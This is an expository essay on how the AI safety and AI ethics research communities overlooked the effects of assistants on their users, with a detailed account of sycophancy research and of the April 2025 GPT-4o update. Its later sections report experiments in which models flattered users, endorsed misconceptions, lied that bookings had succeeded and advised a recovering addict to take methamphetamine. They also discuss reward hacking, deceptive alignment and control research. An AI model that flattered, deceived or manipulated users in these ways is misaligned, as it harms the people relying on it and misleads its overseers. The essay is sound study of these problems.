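The argument resumed two months later, when the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined more than 350 others in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). Alondra Nelson, a sociologist and former White House adviser, responded with the view of a working group she belonged to. According to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, the group wanted urgent attention for both present harms and uncertain future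 ones.

### How sociologists explained the safety community

Researchers then began to study the safety community itself. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examined its web forums, career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, takes a job building language models, and reads forum papers on safety in the evenings. The student chooses each step, but learns both how to do research and what is worth researching from the same group of people.

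On this account, a student who got their reading list, career advice and prize money from the same community would have had few occasions to think of questions about users, even without anyone forbidding them. The account has limits, because the same forums gave a prize to Vendrov and Nixon for proposing to study recommender systems. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine the ethics community in depth, so their study cannot show that the safety community was the more closed of the two.

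The safety community reacted mildly. When someone posted the abstract and introduction on LessWrong, one of the forums in question, the post drew three comments, mostly about long paragraphs. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) responds more constructively. It accepts that a close-knit group risks thinking alike and relying too much on reputation, and proposes a code under which researchers would document their work and share their materials so that outsiders could check and challenge their claims. This would help to catch wrong answers but would do less to uncover questions that researchers had failed to ask, because outsiders can only challenge claims that somebody has made.

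Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that safety researchers may have lost some of academia's strengths when they left its drawbacks behind. For studying users, the relevant strength would be having psychologists nearby who know how to recruit volunteers and follow them for a year.

Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, directed their criticism at companies and governments more than at the community's habits. They pointed out that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting their "trust and safety" teams, which deal with harm from current products. They argued that the prevailing technical agenda could not answer critical questions about advanced AI, and that limiting its dangers required a sociotechnical approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it. The cuts also count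 against the idea that companies could be left to protect users, since those teams were among the staff responsible for doing so.

Some people objected to broadening the field. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* quotes Mike Solana, an investor and critic of content moderation, who thought it absurd to use one word for both human extinction and the diversity of generated pictures. Solana is not a safety researcher, but a more sober version of the objection is that a field covering every harm has trouble setting priorities. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) takes the opposite side. It considers a simple definition, which counts any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems as AI safety, and argues that this conflicts with how safety researchers talk, since they tend to treat bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal. A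 study of the restaurant case is plainly safety research on the simple definition, but on the narrower one it qualifies only if somebody can connect it to a catastrophe.

### How separate were they?

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the separation. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, which left 11,831. Many of these were irrelevant, so they used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts and kept the 6,442 papers whose main subject was safety or ethics. Two human checkers agreed with the model's decisions 91% and 94% of the time on a sample of 120.

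They linked two researchers if they had written a paper together, and counted only people with at least two papers in the collection. Their main measure is homophily, the share of collaborations that stay inside one group. It came to 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. It may seem odd that the total is higher than both of its parts. Working backwards from the percentages, 1,000 collaborations would divide like this:

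- 469 between two safety researchers
- 362 between two ethics researchers
- 169 between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher

Of the 1,000 collaborations, 831 (83.1%) were within one community. Safety researchers took part in 638, of which 469 (73.5%) were with other safety researchers. This share is lower than 83.1% because the 169 mixed collaborations count in each community's figure but only once in the total. If the same people had picked their partners at random, about half of all collaborations would have stayed within one community, so the preference for one's own side was strong. Some of that preference is unremarkable, because people in any speciality tend to write with colleagues from their own laboratory.

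A larger difficulty is that the breakdown has no category for people who do both kinds of work. Roytburg and Miller scored each author by the share of matching terms that came from the safety list. Authors counted as purely ethics only if they scored exactly 0 and purely safety only if they scored exactly 1, and 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network fell in between. The three percentages fit a network with only two kinds of author, so the calculation presumably either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. The 51% is a generous count, since one stray term makes an author mixed. Still, a field where half of the regular authors use both vocabularies is less divided than the 83.1% figure suggests.

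Roytburg and Miller also looked at the shortest chains of co-authors connecting safety and ethics researchers. The best-connected 5% of authors appeared in 88.1% of these chains. (In the abstract, they attribute more than 85% of the links to 5% of papers, but their detailed results are for authors.) When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people writing a great many papers, which is common in science.

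The ethics community was apparently quite scattered, and the average ethics researcher was no further from the safety community than from their own. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were within five co-authorship links of each other, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers. For pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, the figure was 16.9%, against the 21.5% expected by chance.

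The study leaves out journals, preprints and forum posts. Forum posts matter a great deal in safety research, and including them would probably have made that community look more closed. Its data start in 2020, when both communities had existed for years, so it can describe the split but not how it came about. Co-authorship also doesn't show who reads whom.

### Did user autonomy fall between them?

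The printed keyword lists allow only a rough, incomplete check, because each has about 80 terms, fewer than its stated total. Neither list includes sycophancy, flattery, dependence, persuasion or companionship. The safety list has "honesty", "human feedback" and, under the heading of deception and evading oversight, "strategic manipulation". The ethics list has "human autonomy", "informed consent" and "attention economy", in a group mostly about work and human rights.

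A paper on whether honesty in chatbots protects human autonomy would match one term from each list and count as mixed. A paper on why lonely people believe a flattering companion might match no terms and be left out of the collection. Roytburg and Miller took their terms mainly from surveys of the two fields, so the omissions suggest that these subjects were not yet standard headings in either field, though researchers may still have studied them.

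The concepts each community used explain part of the gap. Safety researchers studied loss of control, and in the restaurant case the company never loses control of the chatbot. In Dean and colleagues' comparison, fairness researchers ask whether a choice about how to distribute something can be turned into a computable procedure. A chatbot that praises every business plan distributes its praise equally. An ethics researcher could ask whether some groups receive more praise or lose more money because of it, but the answer might be no even if everyone was worse off.

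Still, researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, had taken up user autonomy decades earlier. In 1997 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published a conference paper titled *Software Agents and User Autonomy*. By 2023 Bennett and colleagues could review thirty years of such work. They found that researchers used "autonomy" for several things, from a feeling of control over a device to living in line with one's own identity. None of the twelve conferences in Roytburg and Miller's study specialises in this field, so the study leaves out a third community that might have taken responsibility for the subject.

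Experiments on explanations show what the field could contribute. Engineers had built tools that explain an AI system's advice, assuming that explanations would help people use the advice more sensibly. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) describes tests in which explanations sometimes made people rely on the AI too much and make worse decisions. Researchers could test a chatbot the same way, by asking 200 people to judge a set of business plans with its help and another 200 to judge them without it. This would measure reliance over one afternoon, but not whether someone who had used the chatbot for a year could still judge a plan alone.

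According to Andrus and colleagues' history, much of the research on robots and self-driving cars modelled human behaviour so that the machine could predict it and avoid accidents. This work didn't have to consider people's autonomy, because a car can avoid a pedestrian by predicting whether they will step into the road, regardless of whether they chose to on reflection.

The division of labour was therefore partly real, but it worked poorly because the results rarely reached the people who built and tested assistants. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. Most agreed that studies of people were valuable, but those with a technical background valued them less and collaborated less across disciplines. The most common obstacles were lack of time, money and access to participants. The wider field may be less sympathetic to such studies, because Bo and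 colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to unite the two communities, and people who volunteered for interviews were probably keener on the studies than average.

### Attempts to bring them together

Some researchers had tried to bring the two communities closer before the pause letter. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2019 that near-term and long-term concerns about AI were connected, because the rules and institutions people create for today's systems will affect how they handle later ones. A year later, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone pointed out that "near-term" and "long-term" mixed up separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are, and how extreme they are.

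Dependence on AI assistants shows why this division matters. It resembles an ethics problem in that the systems exist now and the harm to each person is usually well short of death. But the effects may take years to build up and the evidence is uncertain, which makes it look more like a safety problem. A researcher in either field who assumed that each problem belonged to only one of them could easily have thought this one belonged to the other.

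*Views on AI Aren't Binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) rejected the idea of two sides altogether and suggested ways for individuals to avoid an us-against-them conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) were less willing to drop the distinction. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, they compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers and described four ways the communities deal with each other: attacking, ignoring, politely coexisting, and working on shared problems while being open about disagreements. They warn that polite coexistence, in which one side handles fairness and the other alignment, can leave important issues neglected.

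They recommend starting from problems that both sides already study, such as transparency and weak governance. Roytburg and Miller similarly propose a joint test in which a model must resist jailbreaking (attempts to make it break its rules) and treat groups fairly. These are sensible ways to start a discussion, but they combine two existing lists of concerns, and flattery was not prominent on either. The joint test, for example, would not detect flattery in a chatbot that resisted every jailbreak and flattered all groups equally.

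### A study by both communities

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, by Gabriel and colleagues, is the main counterexample to the view that researchers neglected the subject. Its 57 authors came from both the safety and ethics communities. The safety researchers included Zachary Kenton, who had led DeepMind's 2021 paper on manipulation by language agents, and Victoria Krakovna, who had co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Those from ethics included Laura Weidinger, the lead author of a paper on the social risks of language models that the pause letter cited, and Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at Edinburgh. Renee Shelby, also from ethics, was the lead author of a classification of harms that Silva and Oduro used as the basis for their ethics categories.

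The study devotes five chapters to the relationship between an assistant and its user: influence, the tendency to see software as human, appropriate relationships, trust, and privacy. These chapters total 58 pages, while the chapter on safety has 13. Gabriel and colleagues expected people to use assistants as counsellors and companions, and even to help them choose their goals in life. They warned that the features that make an assistant helpful, such as fluent conversation and personalisation, also leave people open to inappropriate influence.

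The study examines how an assistant might manipulate people, what harm this could do and how to reduce it. It also aims for calibrated trust, in which people rely on an assistant as much as it deserves and no more. The restaurant's owner might reasonably have trusted the chatbot to add up the projected costs but not to predict how many people would come to dinner. The study also says that relationships with assistants should preserve people's autonomy and should not rest on "unwarranted emotional entanglement or material dependence".

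Safety and ethics researchers evidently could work together on user autonomy. It probably helped that 51 of the study's 57 authors listed Google DeepMind or Google Research as an affiliation, since people can join the same project more easily when they share an employer than when they attend separate conferences. The study is only weak evidence against the idea that commercial incentives held such research back. It mainly tried to anticipate harms, and a company risks less by publishing a careful account of possible harms than by measuring how its own products affect people.

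Gabriel and colleagues complained that existing evaluations tested models in isolation, and called for studies of people using them and of their effects on society. Bo and colleagues found that studies of people were still rare in 2026, although large experiments on emotional reliance and sycophancy had begun to appear. Another sign of convergence was a paper by Hewitt, Lin and colleagues (2026), who included the AI safety advocate Yoshua Bengio as well as Kasirzadeh and Hadfield-Menell. They named manipulation and the habit of leaving one's thinking to AI among the main ways AI could damage people's ability to reason.

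## What papers and forum posts were about, by count

Research agendas and grant conditions suggest that few alignment researchers studied how AI assistants affect their users, but don't show what share of the research was on this topic. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) came closest to measuring that share. It counted papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 that had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or at one of six leading American universities.

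### Twenty-two papers out of five thousand

Strauss and colleagues took most of their papers from OpenAlex, an open database of research, by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model" and "GPT". They added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, for a total of 9,439 papers. They narrowed these to 1,178 by selecting papers that contained words such as "safety", "bias" or "alignment", then using an AI model to check whether each one was really about safety or reliability.

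The model also sorted these papers into eight categories, one of which covered the effects of deployed products, including addictive, persuasive and flattering behaviour. But it put several papers on flattery and persuasion, including some of the better-cited ones, under alignment or another category. Strauss and colleagues therefore searched all the generative AI papers again for words connected with sycophancy, persuasion, addictiveness and reward hacking, and called the matches behavioural papers. They also divided each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two of four authors at OpenAI counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

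| Papers, adjusted for authorship | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 1,527 | 3,578 |
| Behavioural | 6 (0.39%) | 16 (0.45%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Medical | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |

The 22 behavioural papers make up 0.43% of the total, or about one in 230. An appendix gives slightly lower totals for all papers, which would make their share about one in 200. None of the 22 covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots. Only about eight of them (38%) also counted as safety research, which is roughly 1% of the safety papers after the same adjustment for authorship.

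The figure of 22 is too high in one respect, because a paper about a program that cheats on its coding tests would match "reward hacking" even though it has nothing to do with how a product affects anyone. The search also had no words for dependence, companionship, loneliness or manipulation, which makes the figure too low in another respect. A paper on why people fall in love with chatbots would have counted only if its title or abstract also used a word such as "addictive". This partly explains why the search found no papers on relationships.

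Even if the search missed four out of every five relevant papers, the true number would be only 110, or about 2% of the total.

### Commercial incentives or existential risk?

Strauss and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that companies have little reason to publish research that could hurt their sales or help someone sue them. The second is that concern about existential risk, they think, led researchers to treat the model itself as the source of danger and pay less attention to how companies deploy it.

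Universities don't sell chatbots, so they should have studied the subject much more than companies did if the commercial explanation were enough. Their share of papers on misinformation and medicine was almost three times as high, but their share of behavioural papers was hardly any higher. At the universities' rate, the companies would have published about seven behavioural papers instead of six.

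Commercial interests may still have held universities back indirectly. Strauss and colleagues write that academic partnerships with the companies that hold users' records often come with tight restrictions, including company approval before publication. A psychologist who wants to know whether users become dependent might therefore lack the data to find out, even with no incentive to avoid the question.

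The existential-risk explanation has a different problem, because concern about catastrophe apparently led some researchers to study flattery and persuasion, though mostly as properties of a model. If this concern put people off the subject, the researchers who felt it most strongly should have contributed least. But the three sycophancy papers that Strauss and colleagues single out came from Anthropic, which has closer ties to the safety community than Meta or Microsoft. Their example of persuasion research is a Google DeepMind study that tested models for dangerous capabilities, including persuasion, hacking and self-proliferation.

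The data show that there was little research on the subject, but they can't show which of the two causes mattered more. Strauss and colleagues report behavioural papers only for all five companies together, so we can't compare companies with strong and weak ties to the safety community. With six papers, a breakdown would mean little anyway. The timing doesn't separate the two causes either, because in their account OpenAI moved towards existential risk and profitable applications over the same period.

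The companies' behavioural papers had about 97 citations each, compared with 78 for their average paper on generative AI, so a lack of readers does not explain why there was so little of this research. The universities' behavioural papers were cited less than average, about 12 times each compared with 22.

### Reviews of the safety literature

Strauss and colleagues looked only at generative AI and at 11 institutions. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed safety research more broadly, focusing on peer-reviewed papers. They searched two large databases for papers on AI that mentioned safety, robustness or alignment, and added papers connected to 11 influential ones, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. After reading the results, they kept 383 papers.

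The review sorted these papers into eight types of risk, building on an earlier classification from DeepMind. The largest group dealt with failures caused by noise and outliers, as when a system recognises objects in clear photographs but not in blurred ones. None of the eight types was about a working product's effects on its user, though the review mentions a worry that opaque systems could diminish human agency.

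The smallest group was "undesirable behaviour", which included papers on machines that resist correction and on malevolent superintelligence. So takeover scenarios were a minor subject in the peer-reviewed literature too, although they dominated the founding agendas and the largest funder's criteria. Most people who published on "AI safety" in journals and at conferences were trying to make systems more reliable. The claim that alignment researchers neglected users in favour of takeover therefore applies to a fairly small community within a much larger field.

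Two features of this review made papers about users less likely to appear. The search ended on 1 November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also left out papers whose results applied to only one use of AI, which might have excluded, for example, a study of chatbots for bereaved people.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which maps scientific research, used a broader definition of safety. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that about 30,000 AI safety articles appeared between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI research. It highlights clusters of articles on data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias, and systems given unfamiliar data. Because these are only highlights, smaller clusters about users may exist. But the list shows that a broad definition of safety includes the ethics community's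 subjects but not necessarily flattery or dependence.

Some studies searched only for subjects chosen in advance, so they could not have discovered a new one. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), searched for robustness, interpretability and reward learning, which were taken from documents summarising recent progress in the field.

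### Whose autonomy?

Research on value alignment, which asks how machines can act according to human values, seems more likely to raise questions about user autonomy. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers on it in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*. They collected passages explaining why the problem mattered, and judged autonomy to be one of the most prominent reasons for concern.

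Autonomy here meant the machine's autonomy. The more an agent can do without supervision, the harder it is to predict and correct, and the more damage it can do. McKinlay and colleagues list harm to human values among the main resulting risks, because people's values may change as they deal with autonomous agents. This resembles the worry that a chatbot will gradually change what its user wants, but they treat it as one part of a concern about independent machines.

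Their selection rules may have left out some relevant work. They searched only for papers classed as computer science, so a purely psychological study would not have appeared. Before the final, detailed stage of the analysis, they also removed papers that focused on a single value, which could have excluded a paper entirely about protecting users' autonomy.

### Posts on LessWrong

Forum posts appear faster than papers, so they may be a better guide to what the safety community talked about. LessWrong users can tag posts by subject, and two tags, *Sycophancy* and *Deceptive Alignment*, allow a rough comparison between a question related to AI products and a takeover scenario. *Deceptive Alignment* is for posts about AI that pretends to be aligned so that its makers will not correct it, like Bostrom's machine that hides its plan from its sponsor.

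The table counts every post listed under each tag by the year it appeared.

| Year | Sycophancy | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2021 | 0 | 2 |
| 2022 | 0 | 18 |
| 2023 | 1 | 56 |
| 2024 | 6 | 44 (to 1 December) |
| 2025 | 9 | not counted |

By 1 December 2024, there were 7 posts on sycophancy and at least 120 on deceptive alignment, a ratio of about 17 to 1. The true ratio could be higher, because 120 is a round number and may be the site's display limit.

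Tags are unreliable because a post has one only if somebody adds it. The deceptive alignment list includes two job advertisements and a seminar invitation, and some posts about flattery were probably never tagged. Moderate mislabelling would not explain a ratio of 17 to 1, but it could easily change the yearly figures for sycophancy.

A lack of products may explain why there were no early experiments on assistants that flatter their users, but it does not explain why deceptive alignment, which was also hypothetical, got so much more attention. People wrote at least 18 posts on deceptive alignment in 2022, when nobody had a clear example of a model doing it. Titles such as "How likely is deceptive alignment?" suggest that much of this discussion was theoretical. People could have written similar posts about flattery by future assistants, but no post tagged with sycophancy predates ChatGPT.

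Most of the early posts on sycophancy were also technical, describing ways to measure it or to reduce it by adjusting a model's internal activity. The most popular, with 163 points from readers' votes, was about whether models that learn to flatter go on to tamper with their own rewards. In 2025, a few posts were about how chatbots affect users. In one, which got 12 points, the writer said they had talked to chatbots so much that they could no longer tell whether their own ideas were good. Another, which got 28, warned that companies might end up training models to retain users instead of helping them.

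The pattern of votes fits the suggestion that this audience was more interested in flattery when it was connected to loss of control. This is weak evidence, because there were only a few posts and votes also depend on who wrote a post and how well.

### A few writers and a small canon

*Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner et al., 2022) used software to group preprints and Alignment Forum posts without choosing the topics beforehand, and found several subfields growing in parallel. This method avoids the problem with fixed categories, but software that sorts texts into broad groups tends to put a small subject inside a larger one.

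They also found that six researchers had more than 60 articles each, according to *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, their summary for the forum. If one of those six had devoted a third of their articles to flattery, that would have been at least 20, more than the whole sycophancy tag. The field's apparent priorities may therefore depend on the interests of a few people.

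In 2026, Anna Thieser and colleagues, PhD students in social science, tried to collect the papers that practitioners regard as the field's canon. They began with landmark papers, followed discussions online, and checked their choices against four expert reading lists. They ended up with 200 papers by 1,815 authors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers but were less central to the network of collaborations than the leading universities. People who had worked at more than one institution made up less than 10% of all authors but over 60% of the best-connected quarter of authors.

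A canon is a good record of what a community values, which makes it a poor sample for finding out what the community has overlooked. If 1% of the 200 papers in this one were about behaviour, as in Strauss and colleagues' safety papers, there would be only two. Forum readers complained that 200 was too few, and one suggested that including papers from the field's fellowship programmes would double the number. Thieser agreed that "every purposive sample is opinionated" and asked for suggestions to balance it, but suggestions made on LessWrong would most likely come from people who already read it.

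### What the counts miss

The largest gap is research that companies do not publish. A company can compare two versions of its chatbot on millions of users and see which one keeps them talking longer. It may also look for signs of dependence. If it publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it did this research and withheld the results or never did it. The problem may be growing. Strauss and colleagues found that the number of papers Google DeepMind published fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they cite a report that the company was holding research back for competitive reasons.

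What people label "safety" research also changes over time. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 history of the field based on 323 events, found 25 preprints on RLHF and related methods in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Over that time, people largely stopped calling this work safety research because it had become the normal way to train a chatbot. A count of only work labelled "safety" will therefore miss some research on how assistants behave.

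Many databases also grow by following citations. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started with about 350 papers listed by an AI model, then added some 8,000 others that cited at least three of these. The model classified about 3,000 of the added papers as safety research. This method could miss a psychologist's study following 300 lonely people who talk to a chatbot every night, because the study might cite research on loneliness, attachment and television but none of the 350 papers. Such an omission is quite likely, since Roytburg and Miller found that even safety and ethics researchers seldom write together. Studies in human-computer interaction could be missed in the same way.

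Finally, counting papers gives each one equal weight. In the data from Strauss and colleagues, OpenAI's 64 papers averaged 278 citations each, and Carnegie Mellon's 878 papers averaged 19. The InstructGPT paper had about 13,000 citations, but their dataset included only an earlier version, with no citations recorded. A single study that changes how companies train assistants may matter more to users than a hundred that nobody applies. So a low count shows that few people worked on a subject, but not that their work had little effect.

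### What the 2026 counts add

The most complete recent count is *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, posted on LessWrong in 2026. It used an AI model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three major machine-learning conferences, based on their titles and abstracts, and counted 2,328 as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, growing fastest after 2023. If research on users had remained a constant share of AI safety papers, there should now be far more of it.

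The count, made four years after ChatGPT came out, divides safety research into 17 subjects, and none of them is about effects on users. A paper on sycophancy would have to go under another subject, such as alignment training, or into a separate class for work on truthfulness and reliability. Subjects with very few papers still have their own headings. "AI welfare", which concerns the interests of AI systems themselves, has two papers, and biological risk has three. The people who drew up the list evidently included subjects they thought important to safety, even if hardly anyone published on them.

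Takeover scenarios were a small part of the conference programmes too. Scheming and deception had 34 papers, and control, which means keeping AI systems safe even if they try to subvert their overseers, had 9. Together they made up less than 2% of the safety papers, while interpretability alone had 657 papers. The contrast between deceptive alignment and sycophancy on LessWrong therefore reflects what one community discussed, and is much weaker evidence of what most safety researchers published.

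That community also accounts for a shrinking share of the papers. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a confirmed link to a safety organisation or funder on the compilers' list. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16%, though the compilers estimate they missed about a tenth of the links to organisations. Open Philanthropy is named in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, and its criteria can explain some of what its grantees left out. But most of the recent papers came from people with no known connection to such funders.

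## Sycophancy: from a thought experiment to a withdrawn ChatGPT update

Only a handful of papers and forum posts discussed sycophancy before 2025, but it probably came closer to core alignment research than any other question related to AI products. In 2021 it appeared in a thought experiment about losing control of AI. Four years later, OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT because it flattered people too much.

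### An eight-year-old hires a chief executive

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Karnofsky's at Open Philanthropy, set out the idea in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), a guest post on Karnofsky's blog. Cotra asks readers to imagine an eight-year-old who has inherited a $1 trillion company and must hire an adult to run it. Some applicants are Saints, who want what is best for the child. Others are Sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term, or Schemers, who want the company for their own purposes. The child cannot design an interview that separates them, because all three will say what the child likes to hear. By the time the child is old enough to notice the mistake, the money and power may be gone.

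The child stands for the people who train a powerful AI system. They can only reward behaviour that looks good to them, and a system that seeks approval for its own sake will do well in training. Cotra describes an AI financial adviser that earns approval when its customers make money. It might put their money into Ponzi schemes, because the returns look excellent until the schemes collapse. If the trainers punish this afterwards, the adviser may become honest or get better at hiding its losses.

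The adviser's customers lose their savings, much like the would-be restaurateur, so the story included harm to users from the start. But Cotra used it to illustrate the larger danger that sycophantic or scheming AI systems could end up making society's most important decisions. In another example from the post, a biotechnology model secretly releases pathogens so that it can quickly produce the cure. Cotra also reports that optimists hope sycophants could be useful, since people could reward them for informing on schemers.

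### The first measurements

Perez, Ringer and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, were the first to measure sycophancy on a large scale, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). They had a language model write test questions in which an imaginary user gives a short biography and then asks for an opinion. For example, a user who sounds conservative asks whether the government should be smaller. If the tested model's answer changes with the biography, it is telling users what they want to hear. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, matched the user's view more than 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and about language research. The study tested for sycophancy alongside other behaviors, most of them related to fears of AI takeover, such as saying it wanted to avoid shutdown or acquire resources.

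These were multiple-choice questions, often without a right answer, and agreeing with somebody about the size of government might only be politeness. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran more realistic tests on five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta:

- **Feedback.** The assistant comments on an argument, a poem or a solution to a maths problem. Its comments were more positive if the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative if the user disliked it.
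- **Standing firm.** The assistant answers a factual question and the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions.
- **Answers.** The user suggests a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure. This lowered accuracy by up to 27%, with Meta's Llama 2 the worst affected and GPT-4 the least.
- **Copied mistakes.** The user attributes a famous poem to the wrong poet and asks for an analysis. The assistants often went along with it, although they could name the right poet when asked.

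The feedback test is the closest to the restaurant case. A business plan is equally sound whether or not the person asking wrote it, so an assistant that praises it more when they did is giving them worse information than it would give a stranger.

### Why ratings reward agreement

Cotra had suggested that sycophancy would come from training on human approval. To test this, Sharma's team took 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic and had GPT-4 describe each pair using 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's views. They calculated that a single feature could change the chance that people preferred an answer by up to about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs consistently had one of the strongest effects, although truthfulness also helped.

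To test what happens when truth and agreement conflict, the team wrote answers to 266 common misconceptions and scored them with the reward model used to train Claude 2. The model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually beat the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the persuasive answer still won 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the questions got harder. A likely explanation is that people reward truth only when they can recognise it. On hard questions they may not be able to, which gives an advantage to a confident answer that agrees with the user.

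Training on human ratings explains only part of sycophancy. Perez and colleagues found about as much sycophancy in models before RLHF as after it. In Sharma's study, Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and that training made some kinds of sycophancy worse without removing the rest. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports that a Google model repeated users' opinions 26% more often after extra training, without human ratings, to follow instructions. Models may also learn sycophancy from their training text, in which people tend to talk to others who agree with them.

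Wei and colleagues reduced sycophancy with little effort by training the model on extra examples in which a claim's truth was unrelated to the user's opinion of it. This works for claims with a known answer, such as a sum, but nobody could supply a known answer about whether a particular restaurant will succeed.

### A problem for the overseer

These early studies treated sycophancy mainly as a failure of oversight. Wei and colleagues introduced it as a basic form of reward hacking, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had illustrated with a cleaning robot that closes its eyes. Sharma and colleagues concluded that developers needed better ways to supervise models than unaided ratings from non-experts, and they mentioned debate as one possible remedy. Open Philanthropy paid for some of their computing, and they thanked Cotra for feedback.

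Their choice of raters also fits this purpose. In the misconceptions test, the raters were not those who held the misconception. This was a sensible way to test whether an independent supervisor can spot a convincing falsehood, which is the eight-year-old's difficulty. It could not show what happens to someone who hears their own mistake confirmed, and none of the experiments followed such a person.

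In fairness, the researchers cared about users too. An assistant that drops a correct answer under mild pressure is a worse product, so reducing sycophancy for the sake of oversight also helps the people who use it. But a study of oversight is finished once it has shown that the model gave a wrong answer and got a good score, while someone studying users would also want to know what the users did next.

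### Models that learned whom to manipulate

Besides paying raters, companies collect ratings from their own users through buttons under each answer. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model learns from such ratings. Micah Carroll and his coauthor Anca Dragan had earlier simulated recommender systems that change their users' tastes.

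The team had language models play users who asked for emotional support, help with bookings, advice about risky habits, or views on politics. They rewarded the assistant when the user was satisfied, and it reliably learned to manipulate or deceive. When a booking failed, it might tell the user that the booking had gone through. In one conversation, it advised a recovering addict to take a small amount of methamphetamine to get through the working week.

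In some of the experiments, only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation. The assistant learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. This would be difficult to catch, because a tester who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance (0.98^50) of seeing no susceptible users, and average satisfaction would still look fine. Adding safety training and having another model filter out bad answers helped in some settings, but in others it taught the assistant subtler forms of manipulation.

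The users were simulated, and the researchers had made some of them susceptible, so the 2% does not estimate how many real people are susceptible. The experiment does show that a developer can end up with a manipulative model without wanting one, and without rewarding manipulation in most conversations. It also connected the two concerns better than earlier work had, because the overseer and the victim were the same person, as in the restaurant case, and the harm fell on the users least able to notice it.

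### The update of April 2025

About six months later, OpenAI trained a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, partly on users' ratings. The company published two accounts of what followed. The first and shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. Most of the detail comes from the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025).

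During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, which measure whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, among other things. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

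For example, suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 10 points and a flattering one 8, while users' ratings give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9.

| Weight on users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| 20% | 9.0 | 8.2 |
| 40% | 8.0 | 8.4 |

The first 20-point change does not affect which answer wins, so someone who tested it alone would conclude that it was safe. A second change of the same size reverses the result.

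OpenAI then ran its usual checks on the model. Results from automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality were generally good, and a small group of trial users seemed to like the new version. Some of the staff who specialise in model behaviour talked to it and thought it "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look specifically for sycophancy. None of the release checks tested for sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for the model's behaviour discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

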